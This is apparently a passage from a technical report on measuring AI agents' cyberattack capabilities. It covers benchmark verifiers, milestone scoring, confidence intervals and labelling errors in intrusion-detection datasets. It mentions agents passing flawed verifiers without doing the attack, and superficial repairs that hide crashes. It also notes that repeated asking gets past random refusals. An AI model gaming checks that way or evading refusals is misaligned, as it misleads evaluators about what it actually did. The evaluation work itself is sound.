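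For post-exploitation, the agent leaves a marker on each host it takes over. A marker in the temporary folder, where any account can write, counts as user-level control. Tasks that require administrator control need a marker in the administrator's folder. The verifier checks these folders periodically, so it could miss a marker that defensive software removes between checks. This could happen on one of the ranges, which runs a program that quarantines suspicious files.

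Liu and colleagues tested six combinations of model and harness, running each task three times. The table shows their results when the agents received only a starting address. "Average" is the mean success rate of the three runs, and "any run" counts a target if at least one run succeeded.

| Model and harness | Web, average | Web, any run | Post-exploitation, average | Post-exploitation, any run |
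|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 16.1% | 28.2% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 14.5% | 26.4% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max, Qwen Code | 12.4% | 20.9% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Code | 8.2% | 18.2% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1, Claude Code | 8.2% | 15.5% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi-2.6, Kimi Code | 3.0% | 8.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

GPT-5.5 is older than the GPT-6 Astra model discussed earlier, so these scores probably understate what current agents can do. The researchers also left out 12 runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue for safety reasons. Excluding them makes sense for measuring what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, but anyone estimating how often the released product would complete an attack should count those refusals as failures.

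On the web tasks, the agents struggled most with finding the flaws. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions from the starting page and 11% of those six interactions away. When the researchers told it which addresses were vulnerable, its average score doubled to 32.1%. Telling it the type of flaw as well added less than one point. In post-exploitation, a map of the network barely helped GPT-5.5, but details of the specific weaknesses raised its score to 46.3%.

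Results also varied widely between runs. GPT-5.5 found 31 web vulnerabilities across its three runs, but only 17 of them in more than one run. In one range, it failed to break into a messaging service with a standard attack tool during one run, but in another it wrote its own attack and took over the same machine. An agent's results can vary this much even if the verifier judges every run correctly, so a single run is weak evidence of the agent's reliability.

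The post-exploitation percentages appear to be calculated out of 41, although the benchmark's description lists 43 hosts on attack paths. GPT-5.5's 31.71% is 13 out of 41, its 43.90% is 18 out of 41, and its 46.34% with detailed hints is 19 out of 41. Every other single-run rate also fits a denominator of 41. Neither the main paper nor its appendix accounts for the other two hosts. A note in the appendix describes the rates as averages over the eight ranges, but averaging ranges of different sizes would be unlikely to give a multiple of 1/41 every time.

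The discrepancy barely affects the headline result, because 13 out of 43 is 30.2%, close to the reported 31.7%. Reading 31.7% as the share of all 156 hosts that GPT-5.5 took over would be a bigger mistake. That share is 8.3% (13 out of 156), and most of the remaining hosts were never meant to be vulnerable.

Another limit of markers is that they show how far an agent got but not how much noise it made on the way. Liu and colleagues report that agents repeatedly set off honeypots and left warnings in the logs, which could have exposed them to a real security team. Unless the simulated defender stops it, an agent that sets off every honeypot in a range can leave the same markers, and so get the same score, as one that sets off none.

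### Real successes that score zero

During the web tests, GPT-5.5 found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for building AI image-generation workflows. An attacker could use a specially prepared workflow to write files outside the intended folder and possibly take control of the service. The researchers confirmed the flaw by hand, but it did not count toward the benchmark score because it was not among the six ComfyUI vulnerabilities on the reference list.

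Agents also found flaws that were already public but missing from the list. Liu and colleagues report these separately from the main score. They did not try to list every historical vulnerability in 15 large applications, which would probably have been impractical, so the list is a sample of the flaws in the software. A low score can therefore mean that an agent found little or that it found flaws that are not on the list.

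Shi and colleagues measured how large this difference can be. CyberGym-E2E contains 920 flaws in 139 open-source projects. The agent receives a project's code with no hint about the listed flaw and has to find a flaw, produce an input that triggers a crash, and repair the code. A repair counts as valid if the agent's own input no longer crashes the program and the project's existing tests still pass. The researchers then run the original input from their records to see whether the agent also removed the listed flaw.

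| Model | Found and repaired some flaw | Repaired the listed flaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no spending limit | 62.6% | 26.2% |

About two-thirds of GPT-5.4's successes would have scored zero if the researchers had accepted only the listed flaw. With the same spending limit, GPT-5.4 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 22 points when other flaws also count, but by less than two when only the listed flaw counts.

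Shi and colleagues count both outcomes as successes, which is reasonable for a test of whether an agent can find and fix something. But the first measure probably overstates the range of flaws an agent can find, because the benchmark averages between six and seven tasks per project, and an agent might find the same easy flaw in several versions of one project. Shi and colleagues could check this by grouping the successful inputs by cause, as Wang and colleagues did when they reduced 35 crashing inputs to nine flaws.

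People have to do that kind of grouping. Expert review is the only verifier discussed here that can credit a success nobody planned for, and the trial on a university network relied on it completely because there was no list. A positive review establishes that a qualified person found the evidence convincing. Expert review is expensive, so reviewers usually check only a sample, and they can disagree with each other. They are also often the people who built the benchmark.

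Wang and colleagues give some idea of how much reviewers disagree. Two of them independently judged whether 300 descriptions of flaws contained enough detail for an agent to work from. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.82. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each reviewer had approved about half the descriptions, they would have agreed on 50% of them by chance, and a kappa of 0.82 would mean they agreed on 91%. They were judging short texts, and would probably agree less often about a complicated break-in.

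Experts can also improve a benchmark before any agent runs. In the last stage of building CyberGym-E2E, experts checked that each project's tests ran properly and covered the vulnerable code, and they rejected 26% of the candidate tasks that had passed the automatic filters. Without such tests, an agent can "repair" a flaw by breaking the feature that contains it, and the verifier will accept the result.

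Even with this review, some weak repairs got through. In a small share of cases, the agent added a check at the point where the program crashed but left the underlying mistake in place. These repairs counted as successful because the crash disappeared and the tests passed.

### Faults in the verifier itself

Some benchmarks award points for attacks that never happened. Zhu and colleagues audited ten widely used benchmarks for AI agents, including the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, against a checklist with two central requirements. The first is outcome validity: the verifier reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. The second is task validity: an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark claims to measure. Seven of the ten had problems with outcome validity, and seven had problems with task validity.

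Their most detailed cybersecurity example is CVE-Bench, which some of the same researchers had built from 40 real web vulnerabilities. They found two faults in it.

One flaw was in the check for a type of SQL injection in which the attacker cannot see the database's answers. The attacker instead tells the database to pause if a certain condition is true and measures how long the reply takes. The verifier looked for the pause command in the database's log, but the command can appear there even if the database never executed it. An agent could therefore pass by putting the command's name almost anywhere in its query. According to Zhu and colleagues, this flaw inflated measured performance by 32.5 percentage points.

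The other fault involved attacks that make the target contact a forbidden server. The verifier checked whether anything had contacted that server. During trial runs, the researchers became suspicious because agents passed this check every time. The agents' machine was on the same network as the server and could contact it directly, without attacking the target. After the researchers blocked such connections, success rates fell by 10%.

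Zhu and colleagues repaired both faults, so anyone comparing CVE-Bench scores should check which version produced them. The repairs do not fix a separate problem that Liu and colleagues later raised. A verifier of this kind cannot distinguish between two flaws of the same type in one application. Liu and colleagues designed AgentCyberRange's address check to solve this problem. AgentCyberRange also uses a listening program to detect forged requests. This program needs the protection that CVE-Bench lacked, because a request from the agent's own machine is not evidence of a successful attack on the target.

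Both CVE-Bench faults came from checking a sign that usually accompanies the attack instead of its effect. An evaluator can look for such faults by giving the verifier cases with known answers. In the three-machine network, these could include:

- a run in which the agent does nothing
- a run in which a person carries out the intended attack correctly
- a run in which the right commands appear in the logs but have no effect
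- a run in which the evaluator contacts the listening program directly from the attacker's computer

The verifier should accept only the second. The do-nothing run can catch serious mistakes. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in the same audit, an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the time and beat an agent based on GPT-4o. Some of the tasks were deliberately impossible, and the verifier counted an unchanged booking as correct.

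With enough test cases, the evaluator can estimate how much the verifier's errors distort a score. Suppose that it wrongly accepts a share *a* of failed runs and wrongly rejects a share *b* of successful ones. If the true success rate is *p*, the measured rate *m* is

m = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

For example, take an agent that truly succeeds in 20% of runs, and a verifier that accepts 10% of failures and rejects 5% of successes. The measured rate is 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.10, or 27%. Most of the error comes from wrongly accepted failures, because at a low success rate there are many more failures to accept. Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true rate:

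p = (m − a) / (1 − a − b)

In the example, this is 0.17 / 0.85, or 20%. The correction assumes that the verifier wrongly accepts an agent's failed attacks as often as it wrongly accepts the evaluator's test cases. This is doubtful if the agent can see the verifier's feedback and keep trying until an attempt passes.

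## Measuring partial progress, reliability and difficulty

An evaluator learns little from a verifier that checks only the end of a long attack, even if the verifier is perfect. In a crude model that ignores retries and differences in difficulty between steps, an agent has the same independent chance of completing each of an attack's 32 steps. With a 90% chance per step, the agent finishes the whole attack in 0.9^32, or about 3%, of runs. With 95% it finishes 19% of runs, and with 98% it finishes 52%. An evaluator who gave the 90% agent ten attempts would see ten failures about 70% of the time. An agent that cannot complete the first step would also fail all ten, yet the 90% agent completes nearly nine steps per attempt on average.

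The Last Ones, a cyber range from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 but never finished, so a pass-or-fail score would have given it zero.

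Averages can mislead too. If a finished run counts as all 32 steps, Mythos Preview's three finished runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, and its other seven runs averaged just under 18. In those seven, it got only about two steps further than Opus 4.6's average. AISI's chart shades the area between the best and worst runs, which helps, but a list of the steps completed in each run would show where the agents got stuck.

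AISI concludes from the result that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access to them. It does not claim that the model could break into a well-defended network, because the range has no active defenders, lacks security tools that companies often have, and does not penalize an agent for setting off alerts.

### Defining and weighting milestones

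A good milestone is a state that a verifier can check, such as the agent controlling a particular machine or having a particular password. Actions make poorer milestones, because an agent can run a scan and ignore the result, or learn the same thing without scanning. In the three-machine network, the milestones could be finding the web server, breaking into it, finding the database password and reading the customer table.

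Researchers do not always use "milestone" for the same unit. AISI's chart of The Last Ones marks nine milestones along the 32 steps, and the ninth is full network takeover, as the news site The Decoder explains. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) uses data from the same range but calls each of the 32 steps a milestone. A score of "six milestones" could therefore mean six out of nine or six out of 32.

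The order of the milestones matters because an agent attempts a late step only in runs where it has passed the early ones. If three of ten runs reach a step and all three complete it, its completion rate is 30%, even though no attempt failed. For example, Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an attack on an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range. AISI therefore warns against concluding that the model is bad at attacking industrial systems. Evaluators can test a late step separately by starting the agent there with the access it would have gained from the earlier steps.

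They also have to decide how much each milestone is worth. A general formula for the score is

score = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where mᵢ is 1 if the agent reached milestone i and 0 if it did not, and wᵢ is the weight of that milestone. Counting steps, as AISI does, gives each one a weight of 1. An evaluator could instead use the time that a person needs for each step. The table compares the two methods on the three-machine network, with invented times.

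| Last milestone reached | Human time for this milestone | Score with equal weights | Score weighted by time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the web server | 5 minutes | 25% | 2% |
| Breaks into the web server | 240 minutes | 50% | 94% |
| Finds the database password | 10 minutes | 75% | 98% |
| Reads the customer table | 5 minutes | 100% | 100% |

If every step has equal weight, an agent gets a quarter of the marks for five minutes' work. Weighting steps by how long they take people fixes that, but the score then depends almost entirely on whether the agent broke into the web server. Time weights can also misstate difficulty, because a step that is slow for people is often not hard for a model.

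Evaluators can also estimate difficulty from models' results. McFadyen and colleagues measure the difficulty of tasks in other benchmarks by the median success rate across all the models they tested. An evaluator could weight milestones in the same way, but adding a stronger model would change the weights, so scores from different years would no longer be comparable.

The number of steps is also a poor measure of difficulty. Cooling Tower has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), but the version of Mythos Preview that first finished the 32-step range could not complete Cooling Tower.

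### When an agent skips a step

The agent in the earlier example finds a backup of the customer table on the web server, so it reaches its goal without finding the database password. If the evaluator counts only the milestones the agent reached, the agent scores 75% for a completely successful attack. If the evaluator also credits every milestone before the furthest one reached, the agent scores 100%, but part of that score is for finding a password it never found.

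A test of how far an attack would get should score the furthest point reached, while a test of which skills the agent has should count only the steps it performed. Publishing both scores takes no extra work, and a gap between them is a sign that the agent took a route the organiser had not planned.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, a hardened range, in every completed run. The agents had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the main administrator account in the company's research section. A mistake in the router's settings let them forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network. They could then reach protected internal services without first taking over the outer machines, as Help Net Security explains. If AISI had made each outer machine a milestone, the agents could have reached the goal and still lost marks.

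Zero Energy has no planted route, so nobody could have written a complete list of steps in advance. Evaluators can still define states that nearly every route must pass through, such as gaining a first administrator account, or reconstruct the steps after the run. But a fixed sequence of milestones fits less naturally as a range gives the attacker more freedom.

When every run succeeds, evaluators can compare the models by time and cost instead. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Many headlines used GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, but that was the best of 12 runs and not typical. Medians are harder to interpret when some runs fail. If an evaluator leaves out the failures, an agent that finishes only when it finds a quick route will look faster than one that also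 finishes the difficult runs.

### How much ten runs can establish

In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved later in its development). This checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

Going from three successes to six looks like a doubling in reliability, but ten runs leave a lot of room for luck. A standard way to express this is the Wilson interval, a range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For c successes in n runs, with p = c/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

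(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

This gives about 11–60% for 3 of 10 and 31–83% for 6 of 10. The intervals overlap widely, but that alone does not rule out a real difference, so it is better to compare the two results directly. If both checkpoints had the same true success rate, nine successes in 20 runs would be split between them with a gap of at least three about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test).

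If the true rates were 30% and 60%, an evaluator would need about 42 runs of each checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would take a lot of computing, because AISI allows up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) per run on this range. The newer checkpoint is probably stronger, since it also finished Cooling Tower, but the results on The Last Ones do not establish that it is twice as reliable.

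A perfect record also leaves some uncertainty about a model's true success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs, which gives an interval of 76–100% for that rate. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, which gives 74–100%; an unrelated infrastructure fault ended its twelfth run. The intervals overlap almost entirely, so these runs don't establish which model is more reliable.

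These intervals also cover only random variation between runs on one network. A thousand more runs on Zero Energy would narrow them but add no information about another company's network. For its set of shorter tasks, AISI resamples both the tasks and the runs, so its error bars also reflect the choice of tasks. With only a few ranges, resampling them would reveal little about how results vary between networks.

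### When one success is enough

An attacker who can try several times may need to succeed only once. Evaluators measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. If they have n runs with c successes, they can estimate it as

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only failures. For Mythos Preview's original result, n = 10 and c = 3. With k = 3 there are 120 possible sets, and 35 of them contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or about 0.71.

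A simpler calculation, 1 − 0.7³, gives 0.66. It treats 30% as the exact success rate and is too low on average. With either method, uncertainty in the success rate makes pass@3 uncertain too. Pass@3 would be about 29% if the true rate were 11%, and about 94% if the true rate were 60%.

"Any of k" is the right measure when the attacker can easily start again, can recognise a success and does not alert the target by failing. The last condition always holds on a range that the organiser resets after each run. On a live network, defenders may respond to a failed attempt by changing the stolen password, which makes the next attempt harder. A company that hires an agent to test its network once should look at the ordinary success rate. One that needs the agent to work every time should look at how often all k runs succeed, which is 1/120 for k = 3 when estimated from the same ten runs.

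Comparisons of pass@k can also hide a difference in token use, because three runs need about three times as many tokens as one. McFadyen and colleagues made a fairer comparison on five non-cyber benchmarks by giving one long run the same total number of tokens as several short ones. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, the average success rate rose from 66% with one long run to 72% with ten short ones. Splitting the tokens helped only when the total was large, and it helped newer models less. In a 32-step attack, splitting them could easily lower the success rate, because an agent with a tenth of the tokens may never reach the last steps.

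### Human time and the cyber time horizon

To track progress over several years, evaluators need a scale of difficulty that does not depend on which models they test. AISI uses the time a human expert would take. Its set of self-contained tasks covers skills such as web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), with human completion times of up to 12 hours.

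AISI runs a model on all of its tasks and estimates the model's cyber time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of 16 minutes, which means it has an 80% chance of completing a task that takes an expert 16 minutes, if the task resembles AISI's and the model may use 2.5 million tokens on it. The model itself might take more or less than 16 minutes.

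In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. That raises the growth over a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI says it does not know whether their results are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

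Several assumptions lie behind these figures, and some matter more than others.

Experts were timed completing just over a third of the tasks, and the times for the rest are estimates. If every time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too long by the same factor, but the doubling time would not change. If experts overestimated long tasks by a larger factor than short ones, the doubling time would be too short and progress would look faster than it is. The six tasks of eight hours or more have the fewest timed attempts, and the horizon estimates for the best models depend on those six.

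The 80% threshold is a choice. Suppose a model's chance of completing a task of length t is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the length at which it succeeds half the time and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is then h × 0.25^(1/β). A model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes if β is 1, but only 7.5 minutes if β is 0.5. If β is the same for every model, both horizons double at the same rate, which fits AISI's November estimate of eight months at either threshold. For the newest models, AISI says its tasks are too short to determine how sharply reliability falls.

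The trend also rests on few models. When AISI left each one out in turn, the estimated doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Data from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering, implies a similar figure of 4.2 months. This agreement is reassuring, but METR's data covers a different skill, and leaving out models does not test whether the tasks are representative.

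Some evidence suggests that the short tasks are not representative of long attacks. AISI tested an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anybody can download, and found that it performed like Opus 4.6 on the short tasks but only like the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges. A horizon measured on the short tasks would therefore overstate this model's ability to attack networks.

The longest tasks are also becoming too easy to measure the limits of the strongest models. Mythos Preview solved all six of them every time. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth after AISI removed the token limit. A horizon calculated from such results is little more than a lower bound. Longer tasks would help, but it is hard to predict how soon models will solve those too. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest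 cybersecurity test in five hours*.

### Budgets, tools and refusals

The limit of 2.5 million tokens per task makes AISI's horizons comparable over time, but it also lowers the scores. McFadyen and colleagues tested ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks with a limit twenty times as high, and all ten were still improving when they reached it. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest model, Sonnet 4.5, had stopped improving at a low level, while the newest, the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview, had levelled off at a high level but still did not complete every step on average.

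AISI notes that newer models benefit more from extra tokens, so a fixed token limit may understate how fast capabilities are improving as well as their current level. But without the limit, the models solve so many of the tasks that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of performance against tokens. Readers can then use the low-token end to judge what a poorly funded attacker could do, and the high-token end to judge what a state with a large budget could do.

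Feedback during a run can also affect scores. In both sets of cyber tests, the agents learned whether they had succeeded and could continue if they had not. McFadyen and colleagues tested the effect of this feedback on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, but not on cyberattacks. Letting the model resubmit answers added 25 percentage points with feedback and 9 without. In a cyberattack, feedback is realistic for a step such as logging in with a stolen password, because the attacker sees at once whether it worked. It is less realistic if the evaluator confirms something that an attacker could not check.

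The choice of harness can also have a large effect, as the trial of GPT-5 on a university network suggested. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple harness throughout their main experiment, which makes their models comparable but doesn't show how well each would do with better tools. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for trying to get a model's best performance, for example by writing better instructions. A person who steers the agent when it gets stuck could improve its results further.

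A model's success rate also depends on whether refusals count as failures. Suppose a model refuses 40% of the time and succeeds in half of the remaining runs. Its success rate is 30% over all runs and 50% over the runs in which it tried. AgentCyberRange excluded refusals, so it would have reported 50%. An attacker who can ask again will soon get past refusals that occur at random. AISI avoided the problem on Zero Energy by testing models without their cyber safeguards, so its results do not apply to the public versions.

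Because so many things influence a score, a failed run is only weak evidence that a model can't do a task. By the same Wilson formula, even ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 28%. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but that AISI notes it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. To claim that a model cannot do something, an evaluator has to show that serious attempts to help it also failed.

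AISI describes its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair for the range as it stood, since better tools could only have made the attack faster or cheaper. But the result does not establish a floor for company networks in general. The range had no security team, and Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, was switched off because of a technical conflict. The router mistake also gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version will test agents from both outside and inside the network, so that AISI can measure breaking in separately from what agents do once inside.

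## Labelling network traffic and host logs

An evaluator can score an attack agent from a handful of checked milestones, but scoring a detector requires a label for each of the thousands of flows and log events it classifies. In *Network Intrusion Datasets*, a survey of 89 public datasets, Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025) compare this task with labelling photographs. Almost anyone can tell a cat from a dog, but even security experts struggle to verify whether a connection is malicious, and different detectors can give contradictory results for it. Dataset builders therefore cannot rely on volunteers to label the data, and they often use rules that label items in bulk.

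### What receives the label

*Towards a better labeling process for network security datasets* (Garcia and Valeros, 2023) distinguishes four things in network data that can be labelled: packets, flows, internet addresses and users. Packet labels are the most precise. A computer infected with malware keeps sending its operating system's routine messages, and labelling all its traffic as malicious could teach a detector that those messages are a sign of infection. But packet-capture formats have no official place for a label, so researchers have to put it in a comment field.

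Flow labels are more convenient than packet labels, because the packets in one flow usually belong to the same behaviour. However, different tools or settings can group the same packets into different flows. Address labels suit a defender who wants to block an infected computer, and user labels suit one who wants to block a person with several devices. In host logs, a label can apply to an event, a process or a session.

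Garcia and Valeros examined 36 datasets and found labels on individual flows in 11. Nine had labels in directory names, seven in the documentation and five in file names, while four had no usable labels. None labelled packets. When the label is in a file name, it applies to everything in the file, including the operating system's routine messages.

A flow label can be ambiguous. A flow labelled "port scan" may come from malware searching for open services or from a harmless machine replying to that search. Garcia and Valeros therefore want every dataset to include the rules that produced its labels.

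### Five labelling methods

| Method | Inputs | Usual label unit | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address and time window | Addresses of attacker and victim; start and end of the attack | Flow | Harmless connections in the window get an attack label |
| Known attack content | Strings or commands the attack used; readable packets or command lines | Packet, flow or log event | Encrypted or reworded attacks go unlabelled |
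| Process descent | One process known to be malicious; a log of which process started which | Process and its events | Work passed to an unrelated process goes unlabelled |
| Script schedule | Start and stop times from the attacking software | Any record with a time | Background activity gets the label of the current attack step |
| Analyst's judgement | The logs and notes on the attack | Log event or session | Inconsistent or biased decisions |

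To label traffic by address and time window, the labeller marks every flow between the attacker's and victim's addresses during the attack. This takes little effort and works even on encrypted traffic, but it is less reliable for attacks that move inside a network, as in the 2023 Locked Shields data. In the three-machine network, labelling the database login this way would also mark the web application's routine queries as part of the attack, because they come from the same address.

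Matching on content could separate attack records from harmless ones. The labeller searches for something the attack is known to have sent, such as the exact query that read the customer table. This fails if the traffic is encrypted or the labeller does not know the exact wording, and a loose search may also match an administrator's harmless query. Labels produced by detection rules omit any attack the rules miss, and a detector that uses the same rules will score perfectly against them.

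Lupinacci, Blefari and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK*, combine content with time and process descent. They built their system to explain attacks, but the same steps can produce labels:

1. Find the shell (the program that accepts typed commands) where the attack began.
2. Match each typed command to the nearest record of a program starting with those arguments. The search only moves forward, so two commands cannot match the same record.
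3. Follow every link from a process to the processes it started, and collect their commands, file accesses and network connections.

The third step finds actions that nobody typed. In their tests, one command led to 24 program executions on average. But an attacker can add a scheduled task for the operating system to run later, or insert code into a running program, and neither the task nor the program has to descend from the attacker's shell. *Multi-Source Cybersecurity Logs* (Niloy, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated attacks that used both methods, so tracing process descent alone would probably have missed part of them.

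When software runs an attack, the timing of its steps can supply the labels. In *A Scalable Multi-Datasource IDS Dataset with Technique and Lifecycle Labels*, Yudha, Lin and colleagues log when each ATT&CK technique starts and stops, and use those times to label the network traffic, system logs and host statistics. Ordinary clients are active at the same time, so a rule based only on time would label their records as part of the attack. A technique's delayed effects may also fall within the next technique's window and get the wrong label. An AI agent's session log can supply similar times, although the agent sets its own pace.

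Analysts can resolve many of these cases, but they are slow. Garcia and Valeros estimate that correct labelling can take as long as capturing the traffic. Analysts often can't read everything. Lupinacci and colleagues, for example, collected an average of over 62,000 log lines per attack. Analysts who planned the attack may also label what they meant to do instead of what the logs record. To check for this, a second analyst could label a sample without seeing the plan.

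### How wrong labels change a score

Suppose a window rule marks 1,000 flows as attack traffic, but 120 of them are benign and 30 attack flows fall outside the window. There are then 880 + 30 = 910 attack flows, and a perfect detector flags exactly those.

The perfect detector has 880 true positives, 30 false positives and 120 false negatives when measured against the faulty labels. Its recall appears to be 880 / 1,000, or 88%, and its precision 880 / 910, or 96.7%.

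Suppose another detector has learned only the window rule and flags the 1,000 marked flows. It appears to have 100% recall and precision, but its true recall is 96.7% and its true precision is 88%. An evaluator who trusted the labels would choose the worse detector. This can easily happen if the same rule was used to label the training data, because the detector is then trained to reproduce the rule's mistakes.

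Very high scores on such data are suspicious. To reach 99% recall against these labels, a detector must flag 990 of the 1,000 flows labelled as attacks. Only 880 of those 1,000 flows are attacks, so it must raise at least 110 false alarms.

The evaluator can estimate the number of wrongly marked flows, here 120, by checking a random sample of the 1,000 marked flows. The 30 missing ones are much harder to find. If they are among a million unmarked flows, a random sample of 1,000 of those has only about a 3% chance of containing even one. The evaluator has a better chance of finding them by searching where the rule is likely to fail, such as just before and after the window or on machines the attacker had already captured.

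### CIC-IDS2017 and its corrections

In July 2017 the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded five days of simulated office traffic and attacks. The dataset, CIC-IDS2017, has 2.8 million flows in 15 classes, one benign and 14 for different attacks. Many researchers adopted it and treated high detector scores as proof that the data was sound. For *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021), Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen re-examined the original packets and found errors at nearly every stage of the dataset's creation.

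One error was in CICFlowMeter, the program that turned packets into flows. A TCP connection normally closes only after each side has sent a FIN packet to signal that it has no more data to send, but CICFlowMeter ended the flow at the first FIN. The remaining packets, usually two, became a separate flow with the same label as the original. These leftover flows made up 25.9% of the dataset and contained none of the attack. They could also cause the program to swap the sender and receiver of the next flow, and because the labelling rule depended on direction, it labelled some attack flows benign.

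The institute had labelled flows by address and time window without checking what they contained. As a result, many flows labelled as attacks carried no data from the attacker. In the botnet attack, for example, two-thirds of the infected machines' attempts to contact their controller were refused but still got the botnet label. Engelen and colleagues relabelled such flows "Attempted" to separate the attacker's intention from the attack's effect.

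DoS Hulk, the largest attack class in CIC-IDS2017, is a denial-of-service attack meant to exhaust a web server by keeping connections open, but the version in the dataset sent the server instructions to close them. Relabelling cannot turn this into a working attack. Goldschmidt and Chudá cite research showing that many denial-of-service attacks in public datasets either do not achieve their purpose or depend on unrealistic settings.

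Engelen and colleagues trained and tested a random forest on the original and corrected data. The table shows some of the classes.

| Class | Flows, original | Flows, corrected | F1, original | F1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| SQL injection | 21 | 12 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
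| DoS Slowhttptest | 5,499 | 1,742 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Weighted average of all classes | | | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The average stayed at 0.99 because benign flows dominate it, which helps explain why the errors went unnoticed for so long. On the original data, the random forest had learned to recognise botnet traffic by its reset packets, which abruptly end a connection, so it was in effect detecting refused connections.

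Part of the increase in scores comes from an easier test, because the researchers counted "Attempted" flows as benign in this experiment. They could separate this effect from improvement in the detector by testing the detector trained on the original labels against the corrected ones. Scores for the smallest classes are also weak evidence, since the test set had only three SQL injection flows.

Counting "Attempted" flows as benign makes sense for a detector that classifies each flow on its own, because an empty connection may look like any other failed connection. It makes less sense for the two slow denial-of-service attacks, where many connections failed because the attack had apparently already brought the server down. A detector that flags a sudden wave of failed connections should get credit for that. Keeping "Attempted" as a separate label lets each evaluator decide how to count these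 flows.

Corrections can also contain errors. Engelen and colleagues report 447,362 "Attempted" flows, which is more than the 442,952 attack flows of any kind that remained after they repaired the split connections. The reported figure equals the number of benign flows that disappeared during that repair. The changes in the individual classes imply that the correct number is 9,103.

Other researchers have since produced further versions of CIC-IDS2017. Lanvin, Gimenez and colleagues, in *Errors in the CICIDS2017 Dataset and the Significant Differences in Detection Performances*, point out that practitioners often treat labels as ground truth and rarely verify them. Their release, CRiSIS-2022, fixes mislabelled port scans and duplicated packets. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, found more undocumented errors in CIC-IDS2017 and its successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018,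 and argue that these errors cast doubt on the findings of many publications. They had to reverse-engineer the labelling rules, and they published corrected rules with a new version of the data.

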